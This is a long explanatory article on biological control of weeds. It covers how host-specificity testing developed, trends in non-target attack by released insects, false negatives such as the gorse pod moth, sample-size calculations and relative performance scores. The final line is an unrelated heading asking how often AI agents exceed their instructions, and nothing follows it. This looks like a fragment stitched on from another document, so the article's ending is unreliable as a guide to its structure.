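The two sides agree more than the tone of their debate suggests. Both accept that vertebrates and other generalists did some of the worst damage, and that close relatives of a target weed are the plants most at risk. Strong and Pemberton, a university ecologist and an agriculture department scientist, wrote together that native invertebrates had the weakest legal protection in the United States and that some risks might still be undiscovered. They also called biological control a valuable tool for conservation.

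Both sides want more monitoring after release, but they disagree about what counts as good evidence. Havens and her colleagues argued in 2019 that people should use biological control less often and monitor it better. Their review excluded follow-up studies that had no comparison sites without the agent. Hinz, Bourchier and colleagues (2019), in *Comment on Havens and Colleagues*, objected that controlled studies usually cover only one or a few sites, and that more than ten years of counts across a region can be informative even without controls. Controlled studies are better at showing whether the agent caused a decline, but regional counts are more likely to detect one.

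## How did host-specificity testing develop, and did it reduce unintended attack?

Host-specificity tests began as checks that an insect would not attack crops and grew into programmes lasting several years. Over the same period, the share of agents released against weeds that were recorded attacking other plants fell by nearly half, and the share causing sustained attack fell by about nine tenths. Better testing probably explains part of the decline, but researchers have also had less time to notice attacks by the newer agents.

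### A modern test programme

Work on a new weed agent begins in the weed's home region. Researchers collect existing records of which plants an insect eats, then survey the weed and its relatives. These surveys show which plants the insect uses when it can choose freely. South Africa relied heavily on such surveys when it considered three leaf beetles for use against invasive nightshades. All three developed on eggplant and several native nightshades in the laboratory, but none had been recorded as an eggplant pest in its home region, so South Africa released them. Hinz and colleagues know of one later attack, by the most successful of the three, on a private eggplant patch.

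A survey of an insect's home region cannot show whether the insect will attack plants that don't grow there, and it can miss hosts that the insect seldom uses. Before Australia released the sap-sucking bug *Aconophora compressa* against lantana, nobody knew that it used fiddlewood, a popular ornamental tree. After the bug attacked fiddlewood in Australia, a more thorough survey in Mexico found small numbers on fiddlewood there too.

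Researchers can drop many candidates at this stage. An insect that also lives on the weed's relatives is less specialised, although CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, may still consider it if those relatives do not grow in Australia. *Making host specificity testing more efficient* (Lesieur, Thomann and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of a quick screen in the home region, using just ten plant species and a gall midge proposed to control sowthistle in Australia.

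Most researchers then choose plants for the main tests using the centrifugal phylogenetic method, which A. J. Wapshere published in 1974. They start with the weed's closest relatives, in the same genus, and work outwards through related genera and the rest of the family to more distant plants, to find the limits of what the insect will accept. If it rejects several species in one family, researchers assume that it will reject the others.

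That assumption has a chemical basis, as Van Driesche and Hoddle (1997) explain in *Should arthropod parasitoids and predators be subject to host range testing*. Related plants often share defensive compounds, such as the mustard oils in many members of the cabbage family. Specialised insects tolerate the compounds in their own hosts and may use them to recognise food. An insect that needs mustard oils is therefore unlikely to feed on apples.

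Researchers still have to use a few test plants to represent many others. Leafy spurge, a serious weed of American rangeland, has more than 100 native relatives, some of them rare. Researchers could not test them all, according to a history in the symposium proceedings *Weed Biocontrol* (Isaacson and Brookes, 1999). They picked species from different branches of the genus, favouring plants that grew near the weed, and then released only insects whose diet covered less than one branch. For protected plants that are hard to obtain, researchers at the University of Idaho have collected the plants' scent in the wild and tested whether insects respond to it.

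The first experiments are usually no-choice tests, in which the insect is given only the test plant. If larvae grow into adults on it, the plant is within the insect's fundamental host range. Hinz and colleagues also recommend checking whether females can produce mature eggs after feeding only on that plant. If they can't, any attack in the field is likely to be spillover rather than sustained attack.

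A clean result is only as strong as the number of insects behind it. If n larvae are tested and all of them die, the highest true survival rate that fits the result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no larvae survive on a test plant, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the survival rate is 26% for ten larvae, 9.5% for 30 and 1% for 300. The larvae must also have been healthy, so researchers need to run the same test on the target weed for comparison.

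No-choice tests can also make an insect look more dangerous than it is, because a confined insect may accept a plant that it would ignore in the field. Choice tests add the target weed and measure preference, but their results depend on the size of the cage. Sands and Van Driesche's *Host Range Testing Techniques for Parasitoids and Predators* describes choice tests with two of the leaf beetles that South Africa considered. The beetles were clearly selective in walk-in cages but lost most of that selectivity in cages about half a metre across. In a small cage, an insect probably bumps into every plant so often that its ability to find the right one hardly matters.

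A choice test can also underestimate the risk to other plants, because the target weed will not always be available in the field. The thistle weevil *Rhinocyllus* preferred musk thistle, but found none on the Nebraska prairie. Similarly, if a seed-eating insect emerges when the weed has no seeds, it can feed only on other plants, as in a no-choice test. For this reason, Hinz and colleagues prefer to rely on no-choice tests.

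Open-field tests use no cages. Researchers set out test plants where the insect already lives and let it land, feed or leave. In a two-phase version, they wait until the insects have settled, then remove the target weed. When David Briese and colleagues did this with four insects that feed on the weed blue heliotrope, two species soon left the plot. A third stayed on a non-target plant for several days, feeding a little, and then disappeared. The fourth quickly colonised a non-target plant. The first phase alone would not have shown these differences.

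Open-field tests normally take place in the insect's home region, where planting species from the receiving country could start a new invasion. A plant may also escape attack in these tests simply because few insects were present. The order of the steps varies. *Phylogenetics informs host range testing for Acacia auriculiformis in Florida* describes open-field tests as often coming first, to narrow the list of candidates before quarantine tests on native plants.

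Researchers then ask for permission to release the insect. In the United States, they send their list of test plants, and later their results, to a panel of specialists from federal agencies, with Canadian and Mexican counterparts. The panel can ask for a missing plant or point out a weak experiment, but it only makes recommendations. USDA APHIS makes the decision after a separate environmental analysis, according to its *Technical Advisory Group for Biological Control Agents of Weeds Manual* (2025). Reviewers mainly judge how much risk to other plants is acceptable to control the weed, which no experiment can settle. They do not produce new data.

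The insects released should come from the same population as the insects tested. New Zealand did not follow this rule with the pod-mining moth *Cydia succedana*, and the moth attacked plants that the tests had cleared. Researchers were more careful with *Oxyops vitiosa*, the weevil that Florida uses against *Melaleuca* trees. They decided against releasing weevils from a second source because these differed slightly in colour and size from the ones tested.

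The last step is monitoring, the only way to show what the agent does after release. Researchers can plant the species most at risk near released agents and see whether the agents attack them, instead of counting wild plants for years. Hinz and colleagues write that systematic monitoring is still rare.

### From crops to native plants

Nobody studied host specificity before the first American releases against a weed, in Hawaii in 1902. The Plant Quarantine Act of 1912 required federal permits to import plant pests. Congress had passed it for other purposes, but officials also applied it to insects that eat weeds. When releases began in the continental United States in the 1940s, complying with the law meant testing whether an insect would harm economically important crops, according to iBiocontrol.

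Hinz and colleagues treat the period up to 1960 as one era, in which researchers either ran no tests or tried to show that crops were safe. Test lists often included crops so distantly related to the weed that the insect was unlikely to eat them. Such tests could help protect crops but gave little information about whether the insect would attack the weed's wild relatives.

In the second era, from 1961 to 1990, researchers began testing insects on plants related to the target weed. Peter Harris and Helmut Zwölfer argued in 1968 that tests should find the limits of an insect's diet instead of trying to prove that particular plants were immune. Wapshere's method turned this idea into a procedure. But researchers usually tested relatives from the weed's home region, so *Rhinocyllus* could reach North America after tests on only one North American thistle.

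American researchers had by then asked for outside review of their work. In December 1957 the agriculture and interior departments set up a committee to check whether everyone regarded the target plant as a weed and to recommend plants for testing. At first it recommended plants that mattered to agriculture, horticulture, forestry or wildlife. The committee later began to judge whether the evidence of safety was good enough. The current advisory panel, under APHIS, replaced it in January 1987.

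The third era began around 1990, when native plants of the receiving country became a regular part of testing. Several laws pushed in this direction:

| Country | Law | Effect on releases |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National Environmental Policy Act (1970) | Federal agencies must assess environmental effects |
| United States | Endangered Species Act (1973) | Federal agencies must not put listed species in jeopardy |
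| Australia | Biological Control Act (1984) | Set up a formal process for approving targets and agents |
| South Africa | Environment Conservation Act (1989) | Brought in wider environmental controls |
| New Zealand | Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act (1996) | Regulators weigh expected benefits against harm |

American practice changed long after the laws were passed. Hinz and colleagues attribute the delay to the policies under the 1970 act, because those policies took effect only in the 1990s. In Australia, the federal agriculture and environment departments now both have a say in releases. In New Zealand, the Environmental Protection Authority decides, and it must consider what the weed will do if nobody controls it as well as what the agent might do.

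These eras overlap. Researchers working on leafy spurge were already testing plants native to America in the decade after 1975, and the advisers who recommended plants for testing had some concern for wildlife from the start. A comparison of attack rates before and after 1990 is therefore between two mixtures of old and new practice.

### Why tests for insect enemies came later

Until the 1980s, researchers seldom ran laboratory host tests on parasitoids and predators unless a useful insect, such as another biological control agent, was at risk. Before then, they usually checked that the agent attacked the pest, did not attack the pest's other parasitoids, and did not harm insects released to control weeds.

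One reason was that plant-protection law mainly protects plants. An insect that eats caterpillars probably won't damage a crop, though one that eats leaves might. American officials long required permits for insects that eat plant pests, classing them as "indirect plant pests", but proposed in the 1990s to stop doing so. The Plant Protection Act of 2000 gave the agriculture secretary power to regulate natural enemies of plant pests. Yet Van Driesche and Reardon (2004), in *Assessing Host Ranges for Parasitoids and Predators Used for Classical Biological Control*, wrote that the United States still had no legal authority to require estimates of these enemies' host ranges. New Zealand and Australia already required them. In the United States, the amount of testing depended partly on who employed the researcher, with stricter rules for federal staff.

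Few people objected to agents attacking native insects, because few people valued those insects. Many entomologists even thought it useful for an agent, such as the fly *Compsilura*, to attack native species as well, partly because some native insects were pests.

Tests on insects are also much harder to run than tests on plants. A researcher can keep a hundred plant species in pots, but a hundred insect species need a hundred breeding colonies, each with its own food. A pest's family may include thousands of native species in the receiving region. Nobody knows what many of them eat or how to rear them, and some have not been named.

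Wapshere's method also works less well for these agents. Van Driesche and Hoddle pointed out in 1997 that some parasitoids choose hosts more by habitat than by kind. Certain wasps attack up to 40 species of leaf-mining moths from several families, as long as the mines are on the undersides of leaves of plants in the rose family. If such a wasp rejects a few members of one moth family, testers learn little about whether it will attack other species. A better test list would include unrelated insects that live in the same kind of place.

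Attitudes changed after critiques by Howarth in 1991 and Simberloff and Stiling in 1996, but there was still no agreement on what testing to require. In 1997 Van Driesche and Hoddle recommended modestly more testing on continents and much more on islands, but urged caution about making it compulsory.

The parasitoids chosen for introduction have since become more specialised, at least according to published host records. Van Driesche and Hoddle (2016), in *Non-target effects of insect biocontrol agents and trends in host specificity*, searched the literature for the known hosts of 158 parasitoid species introduced between 1985 and 2015.

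| Known hosts of the parasitoid | 1985–1994 | 1995–2004 | 2005–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single species | 1% | 11% | 8% |
| A single genus | 21% | 27% | 60% |
| A whole family or more | 50% | 40% | 12% |

Another 11% to 12% in each decade had too little information to classify. The share known to be limited to one genus or one species rose from 22% to 68%, with most of the rise in the last decade.

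These figures describe which parasitoids people chose, and nobody has shown a matching fall in attacks on native insects. Part of the trend may also arise because host records build up over time. People have had few years to find unexpected hosts for a wasp introduced in 2012, so the wasp may look more specialised than it is. This probably doesn't explain the whole trend, because researchers now usually study a new agent's hosts more closely before release than they did in the 1980s.

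### How far attack on other plants fell

For weed agents there are records of actual attack. Hinz and colleagues compared the three eras and found a decline on every measure.

| Weed agents, worldwide | Up to 1960 | 1991–2008 | P value across the three eras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with any recorded non-target attack | 18.2% | 9.9% | 0.061 |
| Releases that led to non-target attack | 14.8% | 5.3% | below 0.001 |
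| Agents with sustained attack | 12% | 1% | 0.021 |

The first result is the weakest. If the true rate had never changed, chance would produce a trend at least this strong about 6% of the time (P = 0.061). The evidence may be weaker still, because that P value fits a test for a steady trend, but the paper describes a test for any difference among the three eras, which would give P = 0.17 on its figures.

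The result for releases looks far more certain than it is, because it treats repeated releases of one agent as independent.

The decline is in sustained attack. Agents that caused only shorter-lived or unclassified attacks (the first row minus the third) made up about 6% of agents in the first era and about 9% in the last. Sustained attack is the kind most likely to reduce a plant's population, so harm probably fell by more than the drop from 18.2% to 9.9% suggests.

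### Did testing cause the decline?

Hinz and colleagues offer two explanations, better tests and stricter regulators. These are hard to separate, because a test prevents attacks only if someone rejects the insects that fail it. Meurisse, Marcot and colleagues (2023), in *Risk analysis frameworks used in biological control*, report that assessments before release have become more rigorous in many countries, which covers both explanations. But regulators can also become stricter by rejecting more insects on the same evidence. That would reduce attacks too, but it would also mean rejecting more harmless agents.

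Some details do suggest that testing helped reduce unintended attack. The share of recorded cases that were on plants in the target's own family rose from half before 1960 to 85% in 1991–2008. Even a simple feeding test should catch attacks on unrelated plants, and those attacks became rarer. The share of cases involving plants that nobody had tested also fell, from 54% in 1961–1990 to 16% in 1991–2008. Over the same two periods, the share that people had predicted, or could have predicted from the data they had, rose from 33% to 70%.

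Most recent attacks were therefore foreseeable. Regulators often had evidence that an agent might feed on another plant and approved it anyway, presumably because they expected little harm. If 5.3% of recent releases led to attack and about 30% of the cases were unforeseen, then roughly 1.6% of releases led to an attack that nobody could have predicted from the data. This figure is approximate because one release can produce several cases, but it suggests that testing did more to prevent unexpected attacks than to prevent attacks altogether.

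The main alternative explanation is that recent agents have had fewer years in which to attack an unintended species and be noticed. Hinz and colleagues left out releases after 2008 for this reason, but they still counted an agent released in 2007 the same as one released in 1927.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the true rate of attack never changed, and people have had an average of 80 years to notice attacks by the early agents and 15 years to notice attacks by the recent ones. Suppose also that an unnoticed attack has the same chance of being noticed each year. The recorded rate would then drop from 18.2% to 9.9% if half of all attacks took more than about 14 years to notice.

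Such delays are believable, since the leaf beetle that California released against *Hypericum perforatum* in 1946 was not found on a related ornamental until 1975. Shorter follow-up could therefore account for the whole decline in agents with any attack. But the same delay would reduce sustained attack only from 12% to about 6.5%, well above the recorded 1%. The gap might narrow if sustained attack takes longer to recognise, because an agent may first have to reach stands of the non-target plant far from its target. The 1% also represents only two agents, released in 1992 and 1995, so finding two more would double it.

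The record is also biased in the other direction. Unrecorded attacks are most likely for early agents with broad diets, so the true rate in the first era was probably above 18.2% and the decline steeper than recorded.

Reusing agents with good records lowers the rate of unintended attack per release. It cannot explain the lower rate per agent, because Hinz and colleagues counted each agent once, in the era of its first release. Reuse may help explain why the rate fell by 64% per release but only 46% per agent.

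A decline in releases cannot explain the lower rate of unintended attack that Hinz and colleagues found. Worldcrunch, a news site, reports that releases against both insects and weeds have declined sharply worldwide in recent decades, but Hinz and colleagues counted more weed agents and more releases in 1991–2008 than in the whole period up to 1960. Fewer releases would lower the rate only if people had dropped the riskier ones. This may have happened with agents released against insects. Hajek and colleagues note that newer programmes increasingly concentrate on especially damaging pests that people cannot control in other ways.

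Testing and the decisions based on it probably caused much of the decline in sustained attack. The evidence is weaker for attack of any kind, because shorter follow-up could produce the same numbers.

Researchers could use existing records to judge better whether testing reduced unintended attack. If they dated the first report of each attack, they could compare only the attacks noticed within, say, 15 years of release in every era. They could also count first releases separately from repeat releases, and compare countries that began testing native plants at different times to see whether attacks fell earlier where testing began earlier. Regulators' files on rejected insects would show whether candidates failed because of new test results or because officials had become less willing to accept the old ones.

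The most direct evidence would come from putting the early agents through modern tests. Many were released untested, so those that would have failed had not been screened out. Testing could have prevented much of the early damage if the insects that fail are mostly those that went on to attack non-target plants. But if many harmless insects also fail, some of the apparent gain in safety came from rejecting insects that would have done no damage.

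## How well do laboratory tests predict what an agent does in the field?

Agents have rarely attacked plants that tests before release had cleared. Most of the unexpected attacks by weed agents were on plants that nobody had tested. Tests are less reliable at predicting how severe an attack will be, and they often flag plants that the agent never attacks in the field.

### Which attacks were foreseeable?

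Hinz and colleagues sorted their 132 cases of non-target attack by whether people could have predicted them from the data they had before release.

| Situation before release | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack predictable, including its extent | 49 | 37% |
| Attack predictable, extent underestimated | 21 | 16% |
| Plant never tested | 58 | 44% |
| Plant tested and cleared | 4 | 3% |

Of the 21 underestimated cases, 19 involved three weevils released or spread in North America to control thistles, including *Rhinocyllus conicus*. Surveys and older literature had already recorded all three on several genera of thistles in Europe. Researchers also tested one of them, *Larinus planus*, on five native American thistles, and the results suggested that it was unlikely to attack them. The European field records predicted the outcome better than these tests did.

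Hinz and colleagues think that a better choice of test plants could have prevented more than 90% of the unpredicted attacks. That is probably optimistic, because most of the 19 cases of collateral damage involved untested plants on which the insects could not develop. A test of larval survival would have indicated that those plants were safe, and the later feeding would have counted as a false negative.

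The four known false negatives had different causes:

- In India, a leaf beetle released against parthenium weed fed on sunflowers, although it had not even nibbled them in tests. Researchers traced the feeding to parthenium pollen that the wind had blown onto the sunflower leaves.
- In New Zealand, a seed beetle released against Scotch broom also used tagasaste, a fodder tree. Researchers had offered it tagasaste only alongside broom, and only in two replicates. In the field, tagasaste flowers first, so beetles that emerge early find no broom flowers.
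- In South Africa, a gall wasp released against an Australian wattle briefly attacked a related timber tree when the wasps were exceptionally abundant. Researchers had run only choice tests.
- In New Zealand, the gorse pod moth attacked several relatives of gorse.

None of the four did significant harm to the plants involved.

### What "under 1%" measures

Hinz and colleagues report that false negatives occurred in less than 1% of releases (4 of 1,517, or 0.3%). This figure does not measure the chance that an agent will attack a plant that passed its tests, because the 1,517 releases include many from decades when researchers ran few tests or none, and many in which the agent died out. It also counts releases rather than plants, and one test programme can clear dozens of plants.

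The chance that the regulator wants is

cleared plants that the agent attacked ÷ all cleared plants that the agent could have attacked

with each combination of agent and plant counted once. The review gives no figure for the bottom half of this fraction. In an invented example, researchers test 100 agents on 50 plants each and clear 4,800 of the 5,000 combinations. If agents later attack four of the cleared plants, the rate is 0.08%. But suppose that only 300 of the cleared plants grow within reach of the agent and that people have checked only those. The rate is then 1.3%. The real chance could therefore be lower or higher than 0.3%.

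To calculate how well laboratory tests predict what an agent does in the field, researchers would need the result of every plant test for each established agent. They would also need to know whether each tested plant grows where the agent lives and whether anyone has searched it for damage. Test reports supply these results, but systematic surveys after release are rare.

The existing counts allow a rough estimate of how often tests miss an attack on a plant they included. Hinz and colleagues classed attacks on untested plants as unpredicted, so the 70 predictable cases should all involve tested plants. Adding the four false negatives gives 74 cases. The tests missed 5.4% of them (95% interval 2.1% to 13.1%), about 20 times the headline rate.

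Even 5.4% may be too low. When Hinz and colleagues could not tell whether researchers had tested a plant, they looked at tests of other agents against the same weed. If those tests did not settle the question, they assumed the plant was untested, which kept the case out of the false negatives. *Larinus* counts as predictable because of the European records, despite the reassuring tests on American thistles. Surveyors also tend to check the plants that tests flagged, so they are more likely to overlook attacks on cleared plants.

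### The gorse pod moth

Gorse is a European shrub that has overrun farmland and forest in New Zealand. The gorse pod moth, *Cydia succedana*, lays its eggs on gorse, and its caterpillars eat the seeds. Researchers tested moths from southern England on 44 plant species and concluded that the moth was safe. European books listed brooms and *Lotus* as hosts, but no larvae survived on those plants in the tests, so the researchers judged the records unreliable. New Zealand released the moth in 1992.

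Department of Primary Industries Victoria's *Application to release the gorse pod moth, Cydia succedana* (2012) includes a second round of tests from 2000 and 2001. Researchers collected moths in Canterbury, New Zealand, and tested them on 35 Australian species and cultivars. Larvae completed development only on gorse. On Montpellier broom, a close relative of gorse, 11 of 25 larvae fed on the pods and some ate seeds, but all 25 died before maturing.

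The researchers also dissected pods of gorse and eight other plants from up to three New Zealand release sites. They found the moth only in gorse, and Australia approved the release.

Later surveys in New Zealand found the moth in Scotch broom, Montpellier broom, tree lupin and *Lotus*. Nearly all of these attacks happened in summer, while the earlier survey had taken place in spring and autumn. It had included Scotch broom and a *Lotus* species, but not Montpellier broom. Australia postponed releasing the moth.

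Paynter, Gourlay and colleagues (2008) considered three explanations in *Why did specificity testing fail to predict the field host-range*. The first was that New Zealand had accidentally imported a second species that looked the same. Anatomy and DNA gave no sign of one.

The second was timing. In southern England, the moth's second generation emerges when a smaller, summer-flowering gorse is in bloom. That species is uncommon in New Zealand, where people had hoped the second generation would attack common gorse when it flowered in autumn. But many moths emerged too early, when there were no gorse flowers or pods, and laid eggs on other plants.

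The third explanation was that New Zealand had released moths that nobody had tested. The original tests used English moths, but the released stock also included the offspring of moths from Portugal. When Paynter and colleagues repeated the tests, English moths gave the same reassuring results, but Portuguese moths could use a wider range of plants.

Choice tests on the Portuguese moths would still have been misleading. When the moths had both gorse and *Lotus*, they strongly preferred to lay eggs on gorse. When they had only one plant, which is closer to what happens in a New Zealand summer, they laid similar numbers of eggs on either.

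Paynter and colleagues concluded that the untested moths and the poor timing together explained the attacks. The two stocks have since interbred, which makes it hard to tell how much each cause contributed. It is also unclear how much Portuguese ancestry the Canterbury moths had when researchers tested them for Australia. Those tests were also small. If none of 25 larvae survives, the true survival rate could still be as high as 11%.

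A later field trial showed the effect of season. Australian farmers grow lupins on nearly 700,000 hectares, so researchers set out potted Australian lupins in a dense stand of gorse near Rotorua, New Zealand. From late October to mid-December 2011, they picked 908 lupin pods and found almost no sign of the moth in them. In early February 2012, when the gorse was not flowering, the moth had infested an average of 36% of the pods.

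The trial lost many plants to disease, so its results cannot be used to rank the cultivars, but the seasonal difference is large. Farmers in Australia usually harvest lupins before the risky period. In 2012, the Department of Primary Industries Victoria recommended going ahead with the release, using only moths from England.

### How many insects are enough?

Tests that use too few insects can also make a plant look safe when it isn't. When researchers repeated the broom seed beetle tests in 2001 and 2002, the beetles laid eggs on tagasaste even with broom present. The researchers suspected that the original tests had used too few beetles, or that keeping them only on broom beforehand had affected the result.

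The chance of missing a rare event follows from a short calculation. Suppose that each larva has a chance p of surviving on a test plant. The chance that it dies is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent larvae all die is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one survivor is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

Setting this equal to the desired chance of detection, called the power, and solving for n gives

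n = ln(1 − power) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| True survival rate | Larvae for an 80% chance of a survivor | Larvae for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 29 |
| 2% | 80 | 149 |
| 0.1% | 1,609 | 2,995 |

Researchers who test 30 larvae per plant, roughly the usual number in New Zealand, have only a 45% chance of seeing a survivor if the true survival rate is 2%.

Withers, Carlson and Gresham (2013), in *Statistical tools to interpret risks that arise from rare events*, studied such risks using a weevil that New Zealand released in 2006 against buddleia, a garden shrub that has become a weed. In early tests, one larva had reached the pupal stage on a culturally important native plant. They reportedly calculated that detecting a survival rate of 2% with 80% power would take about 300 larvae instead of 80.

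The most likely reason is that they wanted to show that survival on the test plant was significantly higher than in a comparison group with no survivors. Eighty larvae are enough to see one survivor, but this comparison takes more. A standard one-sided test comparing 2% survival with none needs about 305 larvae in each group. This matches the reported number but does not prove that they used this test.

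The extra larvae are needed because, in an exact version of the same test, if none survive in one group, about five must survive in the other for the difference to be statistically significant. At a survival rate of 2%, that second group needs about 335 larvae to have an 80% chance of at least five survivors.

The right number of larvae to test depends on the decision. A regulator who wants to know whether the insect can develop on the plant at all needs only one genuine survivor, and 80 larvae give a good chance of seeing one. Eighty is too few to estimate how often it happens. Both calculations also assume that the test insects represent the ones people will release. Testing 3,000 English gorse pod moths would have revealed very little about Portuguese ones.

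### Scoring plants instead of passing or failing them

An insect that can develop on a plant in the laboratory may never use it in the field. In New Zealand, the ragwort flea beetle developed on a native relative of ragwort in no-choice tests, but researchers have not found it attacking that plant in the field since its release in 1983. Paynter argues in *To release or not to release?* that relying on those tests alone would have needlessly blocked a highly successful programme.

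Fungi show a similar gap. Barton (2012) counted 107 non-target species that fungi had damaged in indoor tests before release. Outdoors, the same fungi had damaged only six.

Paynter and his colleagues (2015) looked for a way to tell which plants are at risk and which are safe. They divided an insect's performance on the test plant by its performance on the target weed. If 80% of larvae survive on the weed and 27% on the test plant, the relative performance score is 27 ÷ 80, or 0.34.

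Researchers collected test results for 23 agents already released in New Zealand. These gave 38 combinations of an agent and a non-target plant on which it could develop. They then used field surveys and published records to find out which of those plants the agents attacked.

| Measure compared with the target weed | Lowest score with any attack | Lowest score with sustained attack |
|---|---|---|
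| Larval survival, no-choice test | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Eggs laid, no-choice test | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Eggs laid, choice test | 0.06 | Not given |
| Eggs laid, choice test, without seed-feeding insects | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Larval survival × eggs laid, both no-choice | 0.33 | 0.57 |

The very low score for choice tests came from seed feeders, including the gorse pod moth and the broom seed beetle, which can emerge before their target plants flower. The figures for sustained attack are based on few examples.

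The last row of the table combines the two no-choice scores. Landcare Research's *A prototype tool for calculating relative performance risk scores* treats a combined score of 0.33 or more as risky and describes the tool as one of several that assessors should use.

For example, researchers assessing a lace bug for use against privet in New Zealand tested it on an American fringe tree. According to Landcare Research, egg-laying on the tree was 29% of the level on privet, and development from egg to adult was 17.6%. The combined score is 0.29 × 0.176, or about 0.05, well below the cut-off.

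New Zealand's regulators have used such scores to approve a leaf beetle for use against the weed tutsan. The beetle could develop on native relatives of tutsan, which would otherwise have made approval difficult, but its combined scores on those plants were well below the threshold.

The threshold is provisional. It is the lowest score at which anyone has seen an attack, so new cases can lower it but never raise it. The data are also sparse. Even if 37 of the 38 combinations had scored below the threshold without an attack, the true attack rate below it could still be nearly 8%.

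Individual scores are uncertain too, as the Australian lupin tests with English gorse pod moths show. On gorse, 60 of 135 larvae (44%) survived to the pupal stage.

| Lupin | Larvae surviving | Survival | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10 of 50 | 20% | 0.45 |
| Yellow | 7 of 50 | 14% | 0.32 |
| Narrow-leafed | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.06 |

With a cut-off of 0.34, white lupin fails and yellow lupin narrowly passes. But neither result is clear, because the approximate 95% intervals (0.25 to 0.81 for white lupin and 0.15 to 0.64 for yellow) both include the cut-off. When researchers repeated the test in 2011, 24% of larvae survived on gorse and none survived on any lupin, so the score for white lupin fell from 0.45 to zero.

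Another limit is that a score applies only to the population researchers tested. Narrow-leafed lupin scored only 0.06, yet in one February collection from the New Zealand field trial, the moth had infested an average of 29% of the plant's pods. The New Zealand moths had mixed ancestry, so the score may still be right for English moths.

### Choosing a cut-off

A lower cut-off catches more of the plants that an agent will attack, but it also leads regulators to reject more safe agents. A trade-off curve plots these two errors against each other for every possible cut-off. An invented set of 100 agent and plant combinations shows the pattern:

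| Reject if the score is at least | Attacked plants flagged, of 20 | Safe plants flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 56 |
| 0.20 | 19 | 32 |
| 0.33 | 17 | 18 |
| 0.60 | 12 | 6 |

Here, a regulator who wants to catch every attack must wrongly flag 56 of the 80 safe plants. Moving the cut-off to 0.33 avoids flagging 38 of them but misses three attacks. Changing the cut-off reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better test.

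Grevstad, McEvoy and Coombs (2021) examined this trade-off for agents released in North America. According to Landcare Research's summary, relative performance again helped to predict field use, but common screening methods could not eliminate the risk without also excluding some agents that would have kept to their targets. The clean threshold in the New Zealand study may therefore be partly due to its small number of cases.

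Where to put the cut-off depends on what each error costs. Suppose that an agent would bring a benefit B, and that it has a probability p of attacking another plant and causing harm H. Releasing it is worthwhile on average if

p × H < B

or, equivalently, if p is below B ÷ H. If the possible harm is 20 times the benefit, the regulator should accept at most a 5% chance of attack. If the harm is smaller than the benefit, release can be worthwhile even when attack is certain. The same score can therefore justify refusing an agent that threatens a rare plant and approving one that would only chew the leaves of a common plant.

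### The cost of refusing safe agents

In *Successes We May Not Have Had*, Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues (2014) describe five agents in the United States that they think regulators would now refuse. Three could feed on economically valuable plants, and two on threatened or endangered ones. All five have helped control major weeds while doing little or no environmental harm.

The oldest of the five is *Chrysolina quadrigemina*, the leaf beetle released against St John's wort in the 1940s. In California alone, it helped reduce the weed from more than 800,000 hectares to less than 1% of that area. The agricultural industry saved over $20 million between 1953 and 1959.

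Before Canada released the beetle in 1952, researchers tested it on seven relatives of the weed. It fed on all seven and completed its life cycle on three. In later no-choice tests, it developed on three relatives native to America and an ornamental. On two of the native species, about as many adults emerged as on the weed.

In the field, the agent attacked one of those three native species and sometimes stripped the ornamental. There are no reports of attacks on the other two natives, possibly because they grow in different habitats from the weed. The native plant it attacked has remained common, and attacks on the ornamental became rarer as the weed declined.

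The tests were therefore wrong about two of the native plants and right about the third. Refusing to release the beetle would have been a mistake mainly because its attacks did so little damage. A pass-or-fail test of whether an insect can feed on a plant cannot measure how much damage the insect would do in the field.

Another of the five, a gall mite released against field bindweed, reproduced on all nine related bindweeds that researchers tested, including two protected species. The mite has reduced field bindweed's biomass by more than 95% in many parts of Texas, mainly on roadsides and in yards.

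Regulators have also rejected an agent despite reassuring field tests. A weevil proposed against yellow starthistle could develop on safflower, an oil crop, in no-choice tests. It did not attack safflower in any of five open-field experiments, and nobody had reported it on safflower in Eurasia, where both are native. The expert panel recommended release, but by 2014 USDA APHIS had rejected the weevil because it might harm the crop.

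These cases show that false positives can rule out useful agents, but not how often they do. Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues chose the five because they had worked and seemed safe. A fair estimate would also need to include the past agents that failed similar tests and went on to do damage, such as *Rhinocyllus*.

Wrongly refusing an insect is also easier to correct than wrongly releasing one. A regulator can approve a refused insect later if better evidence appears, although the weed keeps spreading in the meantime. People can rarely recall an insect once it is established.

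More natural tests could lead regulators to reject fewer safe agents. *Non-destructive environmental safety assessment of threatened and endangered plants* reports an experiment on whether a weevil that feeds on houndstongue responds to the scent of related plants. The results suggested that the weevil would be extremely unlikely to attack any of the species tested if it were released in the United States. Scent tests show whether an insect is likely to find a plant, but they are weaker evidence of whether a hungry insect would eat a plant it landed on by chance.

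### Does the host range change after release?

The results of a test apply to the insects tested, and an agent's descendants may differ from them. Repeating the test years later is the most direct way to check. After the broom seed beetle turned up on tagasaste, researchers compared beetles from New Zealand with beetles from the original collection site in Britain. Both laid eggs on tagasaste, so the beetle had not needed to evolve a new ability in New Zealand. Retests of *Rhinocyllus* found that it still preferred its target, and retests of English gorse pod moths gave the same results as the first tests.

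Three retests is a small sample, but researchers chose these insects because they had attacked plants unexpectedly, and an evolved change of diet would be most likely to show up in such cases.

Evolution could still make an agent better at using a plant it can already eat. Manrique and colleagues (2014) studied a moth proposed against Brazilian peppertree in Florida. When they reared it only on a native sumac for several generations, its performance on the sumac improved. The moth was rejected because it might adapt in this way. Selection for using sumac would probably have been weaker in the field because the weed is so abundant there.

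Landcare Research takes a similar view in its review of recent work. It thinks agents are unlikely to evolve to attack new hosts, but that attacks already under way could get worse. It also notes that agents can evolve to live in new areas, as the tamarisk beetles did, and advises researchers to test vulnerable plants beyond an agent's predicted range.

To detect such changes, researchers could collect insects from a non-target plant, repeat the original test and compare the relative performance scores. But this would be difficult if the original test was small. With 30 larvae in each test, survival on the non-target plant would have to rise from 20% to about 54% for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

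## How often do AI agents go beyond what they were asked to do?

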